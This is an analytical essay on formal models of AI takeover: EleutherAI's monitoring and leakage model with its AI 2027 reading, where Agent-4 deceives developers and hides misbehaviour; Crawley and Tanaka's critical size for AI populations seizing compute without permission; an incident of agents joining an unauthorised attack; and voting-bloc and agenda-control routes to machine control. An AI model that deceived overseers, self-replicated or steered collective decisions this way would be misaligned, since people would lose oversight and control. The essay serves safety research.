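EleutherAI suggests roughly tripling investment in safety, based on the threefold figure for monitoring. That advice depends heavily on the 10% line. The table shows the change needed to lower the plateau to other levels, found by solving the published equations with every other input at its central value.

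| Highest acceptable share | Monitoring needed, relative to now | Or leakage needed, instead of 0.062 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9 times | 0.032 |
| 15% | 1.6 times | 0.044 |
| 20% | 1.2 times | 0.054 |

If a 20% share were acceptable, a fifth more monitoring would be enough. Keeping the share at 5% would require monitoring to catch essentially all uncooperative work. Moving the line from 10% to 20% only slightly changes the proportion of high-risk worlds, but it reduces the recommended extra spending by a factor of about nine. EleutherAI could defend the stricter 10% line as a safety margin, since small errors in the inputs can have large effects, but it would then need to justify that margin separately.

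Relative reproduction, *r*, has the largest effect of any input. When *r* is 1, uncooperative AI's share of the work settles near 25%. If *r* is 1.04 and everything else is unchanged, uncooperative AI eventually does all the work. A 4% difference is far too small to measure at present. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a shorter illustrated account, notes that small changes tip the central path into full takeover.

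EleutherAI defends a central value of 1 for *r* partly with the strategy-stealing assumption, proposed by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. It holds that each pool can copy whatever methods the other uses to turn resources into successors. The researcher Dan Hendrycks, however, has argued that uncooperative AI will probably propagate better. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) bears on this disagreement. In its model of natural selection, behaving well puts aligned AI at a disadvantage, but aligned AI survives if people direct their rewards to aligned systems in particular. When people reward all systems alike, the others share the benefits without the disadvantage. In EleutherAI's model, this would mean that indiscriminate rewards push *r* above 1 and well-aimed rewards pull it below 1, although detection and repair may already account for some of the latter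 effect.

The ensemble samples *r* from 0.85 to 1.35, so before any filtering 70% of draws favour uncooperative AI and 62% exceed 1.04, although EleutherAI describes its sampling ranges for self-propagation as wide in both directions. The range excludes 0.7, the value that would rescue the central path. A range centred on 1 would probably produce more than 35% good outcomes, so the 35% partly reflects the choice of range. That doesn't make the range wrong, since Hendrycks may be right.

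Letting the leakage and reproduction rates vary over time makes the outcome worse. With moderate variation, the share of worlds that stayed below 10% fell from 35% to about 29%, or to 25% if extreme swings were more common. With larger variation, it fell to 27% and 20%, respectively. This happens because a bad period can let the uncooperative pool grow too large to bring back under control, while a good period adds little safety.

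One objection is that deceptive AI would break the regularities that any such model relies on. The illustrated account argues that deception distorts the record of observed misbehaviour first, and that changing the underlying rates of leakage and reproduction is much harder. This is plausible for the real rates, but EleutherAI calculated leakage from observed misbehaviour, so a distorted record would also distort the model's estimate.

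### *AI 2027* and the moment of handover

EleutherAI also translated the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* into the terms of its own model. In that scenario, a system called Agent-3 helps train a more capable successor, Agent-4. Agent-3 is honest only about things its training can check. Agent-4 works against its developers and plans to make the next system loyal to itself. It supplies about seven times as much effective labour as Agent-3, a gain of 2.8 doublings in four to six months.

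To reproduce this change, EleutherAI raised leakage from cooperative AI to 0.9 when Agent-4 arrives. In that run, the uncooperative share is already about 25% at the end of Agent-3's period, when AI labour is ten times human labour. By the time AI labour has grown tenfold again, uncooperative AI does nearly all the work. Observed misbehaviour rises sharply and then falls, because the new system needs time to develop ways of hiding it. Similarly, in *AI 2027*, probes of Agent-4's internal activity raise alarms when it thinks about deceiving the company.

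EleutherAI also built a comparison run that reaches the same outcome without any jump. Leakage stays constant at about 0.47, and today's uncooperative share is already near 40%. Developers now observe 2.5% misbehaviour, which would fit this run only if they were catching about 7% of the total, far below the 30% that EleutherAI considers the minimum plausible. The run has no obvious warning sign, so a gradual failure could be harder to notice than a sudden one.

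In one ending of *AI 2027*, as the AI Futures Project summarises it, the company learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. The developers return to a design whose reasoning people can read, slow their research and devote far more effort to safety. EleutherAI calculated that, with leakage at 0.9, holding the uncooperative share to just over 10% would take a thirtyfold increase in both monitoring and repair. It estimates that the scenario's developers increase safety investment tenfold and slow AI progress tenfold, which gives them ten times as long for each doubling of AI labour. If diminishing returns mean that the extra investment improves results only about 3.2 times, the combined improvement is about 32-fold.

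That is close to what the model requires, and EleutherAI chose the leakage rate before seeing the result. The agreement is weak support for either work, because a leakage rate of 0.8 or 0.99 would give a very different answer, and the story is compatible with both rates. The more robust lesson is that a high leakage rate can make recovery extremely difficult.

In *AI 2027*, the arrival of Agent-4 is an abrupt break, but EleutherAI argues that no single handover decides whether people keep control, and that it is therefore a mistake to aim to reach one "in good shape". On its model's central path, nothing special happens when AI labour overtakes human labour. The same forces act on the uncooperative share before that point and for years afterwards, so developers would have to keep managing those forces.

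EleutherAI concedes that this smoothness comes partly from the model's assumptions. The model holds leakage, reproduction and the repair rate constant, and equations with constant rates produce gradual change. When EleutherAI lets leakage jump, the failure is abrupt. The model therefore shows that control could be lost without a decisive event, but it can't rule one out.

In EleutherAI's version of *AI 2027*, the threshold determines when risk counts as high. With a 10% threshold, that happens no later than Agent-3's period, before the scenario's dramatic break. With a 50% threshold, it doesn't happen until Agent-4 arrives, and by then the uncooperative share is already rising toward nearly 100%.

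## Thresholds that the dynamics produce

EleutherAI's trajectories pass smoothly through its 10% line because nothing in its equations changes there. A dynamic threshold can arise at a level where the balance between gains and losses is unstable, like that of a ball on top of a hill. The 40% plateau in the imagined economy is also a point of balance, but a stable one, since the share returns to 40% from either side.

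Whether an unstable balance exists depends on how a population's gains and losses change with its size. If both are proportional to size, the population grows or shrinks at the same percentage rate however large it is. If gains rise more steeply than losses, the population can shrink below a certain size and grow above it. The modeller chooses the assumptions about gains and losses but has to solve the equations to find that size.

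### A population that grows only when it is large

Crawley and Tanaka study AI systems that acquire computing resources without permission and use them to add systems to their population. Their model runs in rounds, each as long as an average attempt to add members. Each round, the population loses a fraction *μ* of its members, for example because defenders shut them down or their computing budgets run out. A successful attempt adds *κ* new members for each existing one.

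Suppose first that each member works alone and succeeds with probability *q*. A population of *N* then gains *κqN* members per round on average and loses *μN*:

change in *N* per round = *N* × (*κq* − *μ*)

The population grows if *q* is greater than *μ*/*κ* and shrinks if *q* is smaller. If a tenth of the members disappear in each round and every five successes add one new member, *μ*/*κ* is 0.1/0.2, so members must succeed more than half of the time for the population to grow. This threshold doesn't depend on the population's size, so with a 40% success rate, a population of ten million systems will die out just as a population of ten will.

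When the members collaborate, they make one joint attempt per round, which succeeds with probability *p*(*N*):

change in *N* per round = *N* × [*κp*(*N*) − *μ*]

The population now grows when *p*(*N*) exceeds *μ*/*κ*. If larger groups are more likely to succeed, a population may grow only above a critical size. In 1932 the ecologists Allee and Bowen found that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. Ecologists call such a benefit of being in a group a weak Allee effect if there is no critical size, and a strong Allee effect if there is one, as in this model.

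### Deriving the critical size

To find the critical size, Crawley and Tanaka need a formula for *p*(*N*). They treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible steps. They assume that searching one level deeper resolves a constant fraction of the cases that would otherwise have failed, and multiplies the work required by a constant factor. These assumptions imply that the probability of failure falls as a power of the work done.

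They also assume that the group's useful work is a power of its size. Combining the two powers into one exponent, *c*, gives

*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀) × (*N*₀/*N*)^*c*

where *p*₀ is the success probability in a group of *N*₀ members that somebody has tested. The critical size *N*\* is the one at which *p*(*N*) equals *μ*/*κ*. Solving for it gives

*N*\* = *N*₀ × [(1 − *p*₀)/(1 − *μ*/*κ*)]^(1/*c*)

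In an invented case, ten members succeed 20% of the time, *μ*/*κ* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.25. The probability of failure has to fall from 0.8 to 0.5, a factor of 1.6. Because *c* is 0.25, the population must grow by a factor of 1.6⁴, or about 6.6, which makes the critical size about 66.

The result is extremely sensitive to *c*, because the formula raises the factor of 1.6 to the power of 1/*c*. The table varies only *c*.

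| Exponent *c* | Fall in the probability of failure when the population doubles | Critical size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 26 |
| 0.25 | 16% | 66 |
| 0.1 | 7% | 1,100 |
| 0.05 | 3.4% | 121,000 |
| 0.025 | 1.7% | 1.5 billion |

Errors in measuring the exponent also matter more when it is small. Reducing it by 10% from 0.25 raises the critical size from 66 to 81, but the same reduction from 0.05 nearly triples the critical size.

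Current evidence doesn't narrow the exponent much. Crawley and Tanaka fitted the formula to results that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 Sol in groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents. The exponent ranged from 0.025 to 0.069 on a cybersecurity benchmark, depending on how much reasoning effort the agents used, and from 0.113 to 0.328 on a test of difficult web searches. With those ten exponents, the critical size in the invented case would range from 42 to 1.5 billion. Each fit also uses only three group sizes, and neither benchmark measures whether a population can add members. Crawley and Tanaka therefore present the fits as a check that the formula is consistent with the data, and don't claim that any current population is near a threshold.

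### What the model takes for granted

In the paper's main example, a laboratory tests groups of up to 16 agents and finds that the largest group succeeds 10% of the time. Growth requires 20%, so the tested population would shrink. But with an exponent of 0.035, any population above 463 would grow. Crawley and Tanaka conclude that safety tests on small groups can't show that larger groups of the same model are safe. They propose that developers enlarge deployments gradually in controlled conditions, measure how success changes with size, and re-estimate the critical size for each new generation of models. More capable agents would have a lower critical size. In the invented case, raising the success rate of a ten-member group from 20% to 30% cuts the critical size from 66 to 38.

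There is a gap between testing and deployment, since published cybersecurity results stop at 16 agents while OpenAI has run about 10,000 at once. But the proposal is hard to apply if the exponent is small, because success then barely changes over the range that a laboratory can safely test, and the estimate of the critical size may be wrong by orders of magnitude. A developer would learn more from finding that success had stopped rising with size than from any particular estimate of the threshold.

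Crawley and Tanaka vary the assumption about collaboration in an appendix, keeping the other values from the main example.

| As the population grows, its useful work | Critical size | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion | 463 | Growth continues |
| Rises less than in proportion | 1,714 | Growth continues |
| Levels off because of a bottleneck in communication or evaluation | 550 | Growth continues |
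| Falls once the population passes 1,500 | 761 | Growth stops at about 2,610 |

In the last case, the equations produce an unstable equilibrium at 761 and a stable one at 2,610. Growth is also fragile, since lowering the exponent from 0.035 to 0.033 would make every population shrink.

By holding *κ* constant, the model assumes that computing power, access and systems to recruit never become scarce, so a population above the critical size grows forever. Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge this and suggest letting *κ* depend on population size. If the invented case had room for only 10,000 members and *κ* fell in proportion to the room left, the critical size would barely change, from 66 to 67, but a population above it would stop growing at about 3,900.

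The loss rate *μ* is also constant, although a large population might be easier to detect than a small one. If the loss rate rose with size, the critical size would be higher, or the population might be unable to grow at any size.

The assumption that a success adds members in proportion to the existing population deserves more attention than either of these. It fits cases where one success opens an opportunity that every member can use. If each success instead added ten members regardless of population size, a group of ten in the invented case would grow to about 45 and then stop. There would be no critical size and no takeoff, even though larger groups would still succeed more often.

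The equations also track averages, but chance can decide the outcome near the threshold. With *μ* at 0.1 and *κ* at 0.2, a population of 72 is above the critical size of 66. But its joint attempt fails almost half the time, and a single failure leaves it with 65 members, below the threshold. A program that simulated each attempt separately would show some populations of 72 taking off and others dying out. A modeller would then have to report a probability of takeoff for each starting size, and would again have to stipulate any single critical size, such as the size at which that probability reaches 50%.

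### Takeoff is not takeover

The critical size in Crawley and Tanaka's model marks only takeoff, the point at which a population starts to grow by its own efforts. Takeover requires control, and the two events can be very far apart.

One reason is that the critical size may be a negligible share of the world's resources. If the hardware due by the end of 2027 can run 100 million agents, which is within Li and Bye's range, a population of 66 uses less than a millionth of it. In the invented case, a population that starts at 72 takes an average of about 149 rounds to reach 1,000 and 284 to reach 50 million, half of that capacity, assuming that resources never run short. If a round lasts a day, a rule based on takeoff would date the takeover about nine months earlier than a rule based on half of capacity. If a round lasts a week, the difference is more than five years.

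Defenders could also stop a population that has passed the critical size. If they raise the loss rate from 10% to 15% per round, the critical size rises from 66 to about 1,050, and a population of 1,000 shrinks instead of growing. If they raise it above 20%, no population can grow, since even one that succeeded in every round would add only 20%. Defenders could instead remove members until fewer than 66 remain, after which the rest would tend to die out without further effort. This wouldn't work if each member succeeds often enough alone, because any survivors could rebuild the population.

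Crawley and Tanaka cite the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026 as a case of agents recruiting other agents. It shows how far recruitment can go without a takeover. METR's investigation, published that August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined an unauthorised attack on another company. OpenAI then moved to contain them.

For control, it matters more whether people can still raise the loss rate. A population of modest size may be safe from removal if it has bribed the defenders or if hospitals and power stations depend on it, while a much larger one may survive only because nobody has yet tried to shut it down. Crawley and Tanaka's model can't distinguish these cases because *μ* is fixed. To record takeovers, a modeller would have to add people who respond to the population, and then test whether their response still works.

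A takeover is also possible without takeoff. In the regretted handover, where voters can't take back the powers they gave to AI systems, the number of systems may never have changed, so a rule based on the critical size would not detect this takeover. It would be better to treat takeoff as a warning about one route to takeover and set a separate rule for control.

Thresholds of this kind are common in simulations of interacting AI agents, and many have still less to do with control over people. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found in experiments that a stubborn minority, in some cases below 10%, could tip the whole group into a position that its members wouldn't take individually. The group could remain there after the minority had left. This threshold is a share of the group, but it concerns what the agents agree on rather than what they can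 make people do. Monasterio Astobiza (2025), in *Do AI agents trump human agency?*, found that cooperation among simulated agents lasted only when a measure of available resources was at least 6. Despite the title, all four types of agent in that simulation are artificial, so the threshold concerns cooperation among machines rather than their displacement of people.

### Lasting dominance between two economies

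Dominance can also follow from the equations of an economic model. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models two rival economies, a leader and a follower, that both use artificial general intelligence. He asks when the leader's head start fades and when it becomes effectively permanent. The model measures each gap between the two economies as the logarithm of a ratio, so a gap of zero means they are equal.

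| Gap | What widens it | What narrows it |
|---|---|---|
| Technology, or how good the AI is | Experience gained from using AI and, in some runs, the technology gap itself | Imitation and the spread of knowledge |
| Deployment, or how much work AI does | Better technology | Saturation, imitation and shortages of hardware |
| Hardware | Higher income, which the leader reinvests | The follower's own investment and new suppliers |

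The gap in income per head depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital such as factories. Capital adjusts to differences in productivity almost immediately in half of the runs and slowly in the other half.

When hardware is plentiful, technology and deployment form a loop. Better AI leads to wider use, and wider use produces data and experience that improve the AI. If both gaps would shrink by themselves, they nevertheless widen when

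learning from use × uptake of better AI > erosion of the technology gap × erosion of the deployment gap

Suppose each gap by itself would shrink at 20% a year, so the right-hand side is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If learning and uptake are both 0.15, their product is 0.0225 and the gaps eventually halve about every 14 years. If both are 0.25, the product is 0.0625 and the gaps double about every 14 years. If a technology gap widens by itself, as it might when AI speeds up AI research, the lead always grows.

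As long as hardware is plentiful, slow capital delays the growth of the income gap but doesn't affect whether the lead grows. Scarce hardware changes the condition for the lead to grow, which then involves the hardware gap and, if capital is also slow, the capital gap. Sytsma derives the condition for each case from the eigenvalues of the equations, which give the rates at which particular combinations of gaps grow or shrink. If at least one combination grows, he classifies the run as a decisive economic advantage, meaning that the lead reinforces itself and the follower can't feasibly restore the balance in time.

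This threshold differs from Crawley and Tanaka's critical size because it applies to the strength of the feedback, not to the size of the lead. Above it, even a 1% lead will grow, and below it, even a large lead will fade. It is closer to their case without collaboration, in which a population of any size grows or shrinks depending on each member's chance of success. A modeller therefore can't define the point of lasting dominance as a level of the leader's income, because the same lead could grow in one economy and fade in another.

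### Two thresholds in one set of runs

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from wide ranges and giving the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. He also stipulated a threshold, which a run meets if the leader's income per head reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Here are the results for the shortest and longest head starts.

| Head start | Capital adjusts | Lead fades | Lead grows but stays below 100 times | Lead reaches 100 times |
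|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Slowly | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 3 months | Quickly | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 24 months | Slowly | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |
| 24 months | Quickly | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |

The lead fades in about 20% of runs whatever the head start, as expected if the strength of the feedback determines whether the lead grows or fades. The head start does affect how many runs reach the hundredfold threshold within the 20 years.

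A leader can cross the dynamic threshold and still have only a small advantage. In the runs where the lead grows but stays below 100 times, the leader's income after 20 years is on average only about 30% higher than the follower's. Sytsma's criterion would classify these runs as decisive advantages, although many pairs of countries have larger income differences today. The stipulated threshold of 100 times is useful because it separates these runs from the extreme cases. Its exact level hardly matters, since lowering it to 50 times would add only about one percentage point to the share of runs above it.

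The percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. He draws the rate at which a technology gap changes by itself evenly from −0.30 to 0.50 a year, so the gap widens on its own in 62.5% of draws, and those draws lead to divergence almost by assumption. The upper limit combines estimates of how much automated research would speed up software progress with assumptions that half of the progress matters for the economy and a quarter of the speed-up remains exclusive to the leader. Sytsma describes the results as patterns under uncertainty, not forecasts. The lead grows in 80% of runs, but that doesn't mean there is an 80% chance of dominance.

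About 96% of the 2,024 runs that reached the hundredfold line had self-reinforcing technology. In another 80 runs, the leader reached it by reinvesting its income in hardware, and in two, the loop between technology and deployment was enough. Lasting dominance therefore doesn't require AI that improves itself, but the model rarely produces extreme dominance without it.

Sytsma then let the follower respond once the leader's income was five times its own. A strong package of restrictions on the leader's technology and hardware prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of runs without self-reinforcing technology, but in only about 12% of runs with it. Acting earlier raised the 12% figure to around 25%. A run that has crossed the dynamic threshold may therefore still be reversible, because the follower's response can weaken the feedback enough to move the threshold.

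### From rival economies to machines and people

Sytsma says that a decisive economic advantage doesn't mean the leader can coerce anyone. Such an advantage might lead to control, but his model doesn't test this because it has no armies, laws or alliances. The model also assumes that AI systems reliably do what their operators intend, so none of his runs contains a machine takeover.

The method could still help someone who models machines against humans. The modeller could treat machines as the leader and people as the follower, then examine both how large the machines' share is and whether their lead would keep growing if people tried to narrow it. A 30% share that reinforces itself may be more worrying than a 60% share that people can reduce by retraining staff or changing suppliers. Based on the model, it would also be useful to record what drives the lead, since restrictions that work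 when the cause is reinvestment may do little when the cause is AI that improves itself.

The forces that narrow the gaps would need new interpretations. A rival country can copy the leader's technology and train its own engineers, but people can't copy a machine's speed. They might still catch up by using other AI systems that remain under their control. Nobody has measured how quickly that would reduce a machine's lead, and this rate determines which side of the threshold a run falls on.

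Reinvestment doesn't carry over directly either. A richer country can tax its citizens and build data centres, but a machine population can reinvest only the money it directs. The two economies in Sytsma's model are also separate, whereas machines and people work in the same firms and use the same power grid. A machine population that shut people out might damage its own supply of chips and repairs.

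Sytsma's assumption that AI can replace human labour completely matters more for people than for the rivalry between countries. In such an economy, people have an income only if they own capital or receive transfers, and they can't gain influence by refusing to work. Citizens of the leading economy could be extremely rich and still depend on AI systems to run everything they own. If those systems stopped obeying, the leading economy's advantage would pass to the AI systems, even if the gaps between countries in technology, deployment, hardware and income stayed the same.

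## Deciding collective choices without a majority

Sytsma's model does not include parliaments, boardrooms or courts, where people make many important decisions by voting or another joint procedure. Machines could control those decisions with fewer than half of the votes, or with none. To model this, a researcher needs to know which groups can decide the outcome under the rules, how likely their members are to vote together, and who chooses the options.

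### Decisive coalitions

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how groups turn their members' preferences into a joint decision. A coalition is any set of members, and it is decisive if it gets its way whenever its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. In a body of 100 members with one vote each, where a proposal needs 51 votes, any 60 members form a decisive coalition, but only groups of exactly 51 are minimal. There are about 10²⁹ such groups. Under other rules, one member may be decisive alone. *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016), which applies the idea to combining the beliefs of several agents, uses the term "dictator" for that member.

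A group too small to pass anything can still block proposals. In a body with 100 votes, if passing a proposal takes 51 votes, blocking it takes 50. Many constitutions require two thirds of the votes for an amendment, so passing one takes 67 votes and blocking it takes only 34. If machines held 34 votes in such a body, they couldn't enact anything themselves, but they could block any amendment to take those votes away, so people could not legally reverse the handover without their agreement.

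### RAND's formal model of human agency

The RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses decisive coalitions to track how much power people have over collective decisions. It proposes three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and how many humans and AI systems the minimal ones contain.

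The report also identifies three ways AI can erode human agency. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people have a role in decisions. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power as members of the groups that decide. In AI agenda control, AI systems shape which options reach the people who choose.

An invented committee of five, which decides by simple majority, shows why it helps to track more than one metric.

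| Who decides | Number of minimal coalitions | Size of each | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five humans | 10 | 3 | All human |
| Three humans, after automation removes two seats | 3 | 2 | All human |
| Three humans and two AIs | 10 | 3 | One all human, nine mixed |
| Two humans and three AIs | 10 | 3 | One all AI, nine mixed |
| One AI | 1 | 1 | All AI |

Removing two people changes the number and size of the minimal coalitions but not their composition. Giving two seats to AIs changes only their composition. If the modeller worked out the coalitions from the voting rule alone, agenda control would not change the first row, because the same five people would still hold all the votes.

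The last row is an example of what Moon and Boudreaux call the terminal state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. They suggest monitoring how far a society is from this state. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not recover from it. The AIs in control would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex.

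Defining takeover as having exactly one minimal decisive coalition would be both too broad and too late. It would include a committee of five humans who act only when they all agree, since their one minimal coalition is all five. It would also miss the committee of two humans and three AIs, which still has ten minimal coalitions although the AIs can settle every vote if they agree. It would be better to record a possible takeover as soon as some decisive coalition contains no humans, which happens when AIs get their third seat.

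Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in decisive coalitions for high-stakes areas such as democratic government, military applications and critical infrastructure. Such a minimum would limit machine votes. In the body of 100, machines can have at most 50 votes if every decisive coalition must include at least one human, and at most 25 if humans must make up most of every minimal coalition. Policymakers still have to choose between these safeguards, so the coalition approach doesn't remove the need to stipulate a level.

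A human seat also offers little protection if its holder approves whatever a machine recommends. Boudreaux suggests recording how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI has authority over. A low override rate is ambiguous because the official may be deferring to the AI or may agree with it. An auditor could distinguish the two by inserting bad recommendations and counting how many the official rejects. Boudreaux and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models affect human decision-making.

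### The Banzhaf measure

A count of coalitions does not show which are likely to form. To measure one voter's power, the Banzhaf measure, which Lionel Penrose proposed in 1946 and the lawyer John Banzhaf later reinvented, assumes that every other voter independently tosses a fair coin to decide between yes and no. The voter's power is the chance of being pivotal, meaning that the proposal passes if they vote yes and fails if they vote no.

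Suppose three shareholders have 49, 49 and 2 votes, and a proposal needs 51. Any two of them can pass it, so each is pivotal when the other two disagree, which happens half the time. The shareholder with 2 votes therefore has as much power as either of the others.

The measure can also treat a bloc that always votes together as one voter. With 100 votes and a quota of 51, a bloc of 10 machines is pivotal if between 41 and 50 of the other 90 voters vote yes. The number who vote yes averages 45, with a standard deviation of about 4.7, so it falls in that range about 71% of the time.

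The ten machines have this power because they vote as a bloc. If they voted independently, as the humans do, each voter would be pivotal 8% of the time. With the bloc, each human's chance of being pivotal falls to 4.8%. The bloc has ten times as many votes as a human but is about 15 times as likely to change the result.

Suppose machines hold 40 of 100 votes and vote as a bloc. If the other 60 voters act independently, the machines decide the outcome whenever between 11 and 50 of those voters say yes, which happens in all but about one vote in ten million. But if the other 60 also form a bloc, they can pass or defeat anything themselves, and the machines have no power with the same 40 votes.

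The 60 humans don't need to unite completely to counter the machine bloc of 40. The next table shows how the machine bloc fares when some humans vote as a bloc that is equally likely to say yes or no, and the rest vote independently.

| Humans who vote together | Chance that the machine bloc is pivotal |
|---|---|
| None | Almost 100% |
| 30 | 96% |
| 40 | 50% |
| 45 | 11% |
| 50 | 0.05% |
| 51 or more | 0% |

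Uniting half of the humans makes little difference, but uniting another 15 or 20 removes most of the machines' power. A model that tracked only the machines' share of votes would not show this loss, because their share stays at 40%.

Divisions among the machines also matter. If four rival companies each control 10 of the 40 machine votes, and the companies and the 60 humans all vote independently, each company's bloc is pivotal only about 37% of the time.

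The calculation also assumes that everyone votes. If a proposal needs only a majority of the votes cast, and all 40 machines vote but only 39 of the 60 humans do, the machines have a majority. Machines that always vote could therefore win control when human turnout is low, without any increase in their share of eligible voters.

### Testing the independence assumption

Under the coin-tossing assumption, a small bloc can usually decide the result in a large electorate. If a million people toss coins, the number of yes votes has a standard deviation of only 500. A united bloc of 1,000 machines, about 0.1% of the total, would decide the result about 68% of the time, and a bloc of 3,000 would decide it about 99.7% of the time. Elections with a million voters are rarely so close. If each person instead had a 51% chance of voting yes, the average lead would be 20,000 votes, and the bloc of 1,000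 would almost never affect the result.

Smaller bodies are less sensitive, but a small bloc still depends heavily on evenly divided opinion. The next table applies two other assumptions to the 100-vote body. In the third row, each person has a 70% chance of voting yes. In the last row, each proposal has its own level of popularity, equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, and people vote independently given that level. This is a simple way to represent voters who respond to the same news or arguments.

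| How the humans vote | Bloc of 10 is pivotal | Bloc of 40 is pivotal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of yes | 71% | Almost 100% |
| 60% chance of yes | 22% | Almost 100% |
| 70% chance of yes | Less than 1% | 99% |
| Popularity varies by proposal | 11% | 66% |

Under the last assumption, the small bloc's power is close to its share of the votes, while the large bloc still has much more power than its share. The finding that 40 united votes can dominate a divided body is therefore fairly robust, but the 71% figure for the bloc of 10 depends on which assumption is used.

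Independence also matters for constitutional design. In *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond*, Kirsch (2006) considers how much weight each member state should have in the Council of the European Union. Penrose's traditional answer is that a state's voting power should be proportional to the square root of its population, so a state with four times as many people would have twice as much power. The reasoning is that if citizens vote independently, each citizen's chance of deciding a national vote is inversely proportional to the square root of the population. Kirsch concentrates on cases in which citizens do not vote independently.

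Defenders of the Banzhaf measure reply that it isolates the power people get from the voting rule itself, before anyone knows the issues or the voters' opinions, and doesn't predict real votes. That makes it useful for comparing constitutions, which may outlast every present alliance. But a takeover model has to represent what particular machines and people could do, so it should include their likely alliances.

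The measure can also be wrong when people vote with the machines. Suppose 51 of the 90 humans always follow the advice of the ten machines. Every result then matches the machines' advice, but their own votes are never pivotal because the 51 followers are enough to decide the vote. A modeller who held those followers' votes fixed when testing the machines' ten votes would calculate the machines' power as zero, even though they controlled every result.

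Such dependence on advice might arise for ordinary reasons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* suggests that AI could help people respond to many more ballot initiatives, perhaps hundreds on one ballot. If millions of voters used the same model, a slight bias in it could move their votes in the same direction, even if no AI had the legal right to vote. To detect this, the modeller should change the machines' advice, not just their votes, in a copy of the simulation and see whether the result changes.

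### Agenda control

An AI can influence a decision by choosing which options people vote on, even if it neither votes nor advises. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux calls this the subtlest of the three routes, because people wouldn't know about the options the AI had excluded.

Suppose a city council is deciding what percentage of its budget AI systems may spend without human approval. Its five members prefer 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and each votes for whichever option is closer to their preference. If anyone can propose an amendment, the council should settle on 30%, the middle position, because it beats any alternative in a direct vote.

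Now suppose that only an AI system, which has no vote, can make proposals, and that the figure stays at zero if the council rejects them. The system proposes 59%. The member who wants 30% votes in favour, because 59% is 29 points away from 30% and zero is 30 points away. The members who want 40% and 50% also vote in favour, so the proposal passes by three votes to two and sets a higher figure than any member wanted.

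All five members would then vote to reduce the figure to 50% if they could, but the system never has to propose it. Its control over proposals lets it obtain a favourable outcome and keep it in place.

The AI's power depends on what happens if members reject its proposal. If rejection left the figure at 25% instead of zero, the member who wants 30% would reject 35% or more, so the highest whole number that could pass would be 34%. An AI that alone can make proposals therefore has the most influence when rejecting them would lead to a very bad outcome, as it might in an emergency.

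*AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025) uses a similar setting, in which a mediator suggests compromises and members vote on them. In one version of the model, members vote based on distances from their own ideal points. Such a mediator could help people find an agreement they would have missed. But if many acceptable compromises exist, the mediator's choice among them determines who gains most, and a record of approving votes wouldn't reveal any bias in that choice.

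The order of votes can matter even when nobody hides an option. *COMPLEXITIES OF MAJORITY VOTING* starts from voters who each rank the alternatives consistently, so that a voter who prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* also prefers *x* to *z*. A majority of such voters can still be inconsistent. Suppose that three council members rank three projects as follows:

- Ana prefers the hospital to the school, and the school to the road.
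- Ben prefers the school to the road, and the road to the hospital.
- Cara prefers the road to the hospital, and the hospital to the school.

The hospital beats the school by two votes to one, the school beats the road, and the road beats the hospital. An AI scheduler can make the hospital win by putting the school against the road first. The school wins and then loses to the hospital. The scheduler could make either of the other projects win by changing the order.

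Ben could upset this plan by voting for the road in the first round, even though he prefers the school. The road would then beat the hospital, the project he likes least. A scheduler that expected such tactics could choose another order that still leads to the hospital, but it would need to know the members' preferences and predict how they would vote. An AI that had read all the council's correspondence might be well placed to do that.

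People can weaken agenda control by keeping the right to add options, using several independent advisers, or letting members change the order of votes. A modeller can measure agenda control by restoring the excluded options in a copy of the run and checking how often the outcome changes. If it rarely changes, the machine's control over the agenda has little effect on decisions.

### Control by minority shareholders

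Companies provide real-world evidence on control without a majority, because researchers can observe who owns their shares. *The network of global corporate control* (Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston, 2011) traces the ownership of 43,060 transnational corporations using a 2007 database. The resulting network contains about 600,000 companies and shareholders and just over a million ownership links.

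Ownership doesn't show who controls a company, so the researchers had to estimate it. They used three rules:

- Under the linear rule, control equals ownership, so a shareholder with 10% of the shares has 10% of the control.
- Under the threshold rule, a shareholder with more than 50% has full control and everyone else has none.
- Under the relative rule, control equals the square of a shareholder's stake divided by the sum of the squares of all the stakes.

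The relative rule, from Glattfelder and Battiston's earlier study *Backbone of complex networks of corporations* (2009), gives a small stake a great deal of control if the other stakes are much smaller. The next table applies the three rules to the voting examples, treating each vote as 1% of a company's shares, and compares them with the Banzhaf measure.

| Stake and opposition | Linear rule | Threshold rule | Relative rule | Banzhaf measure |
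|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% against 90 holders of 1% | 10% | 0% | 53% | 71% |
| 40% against 60 holders of 1% | 40% | 0% | 96% | Almost 100% |
| 40% against one holder of 60% | 40% | 0% | 31% | 0% |

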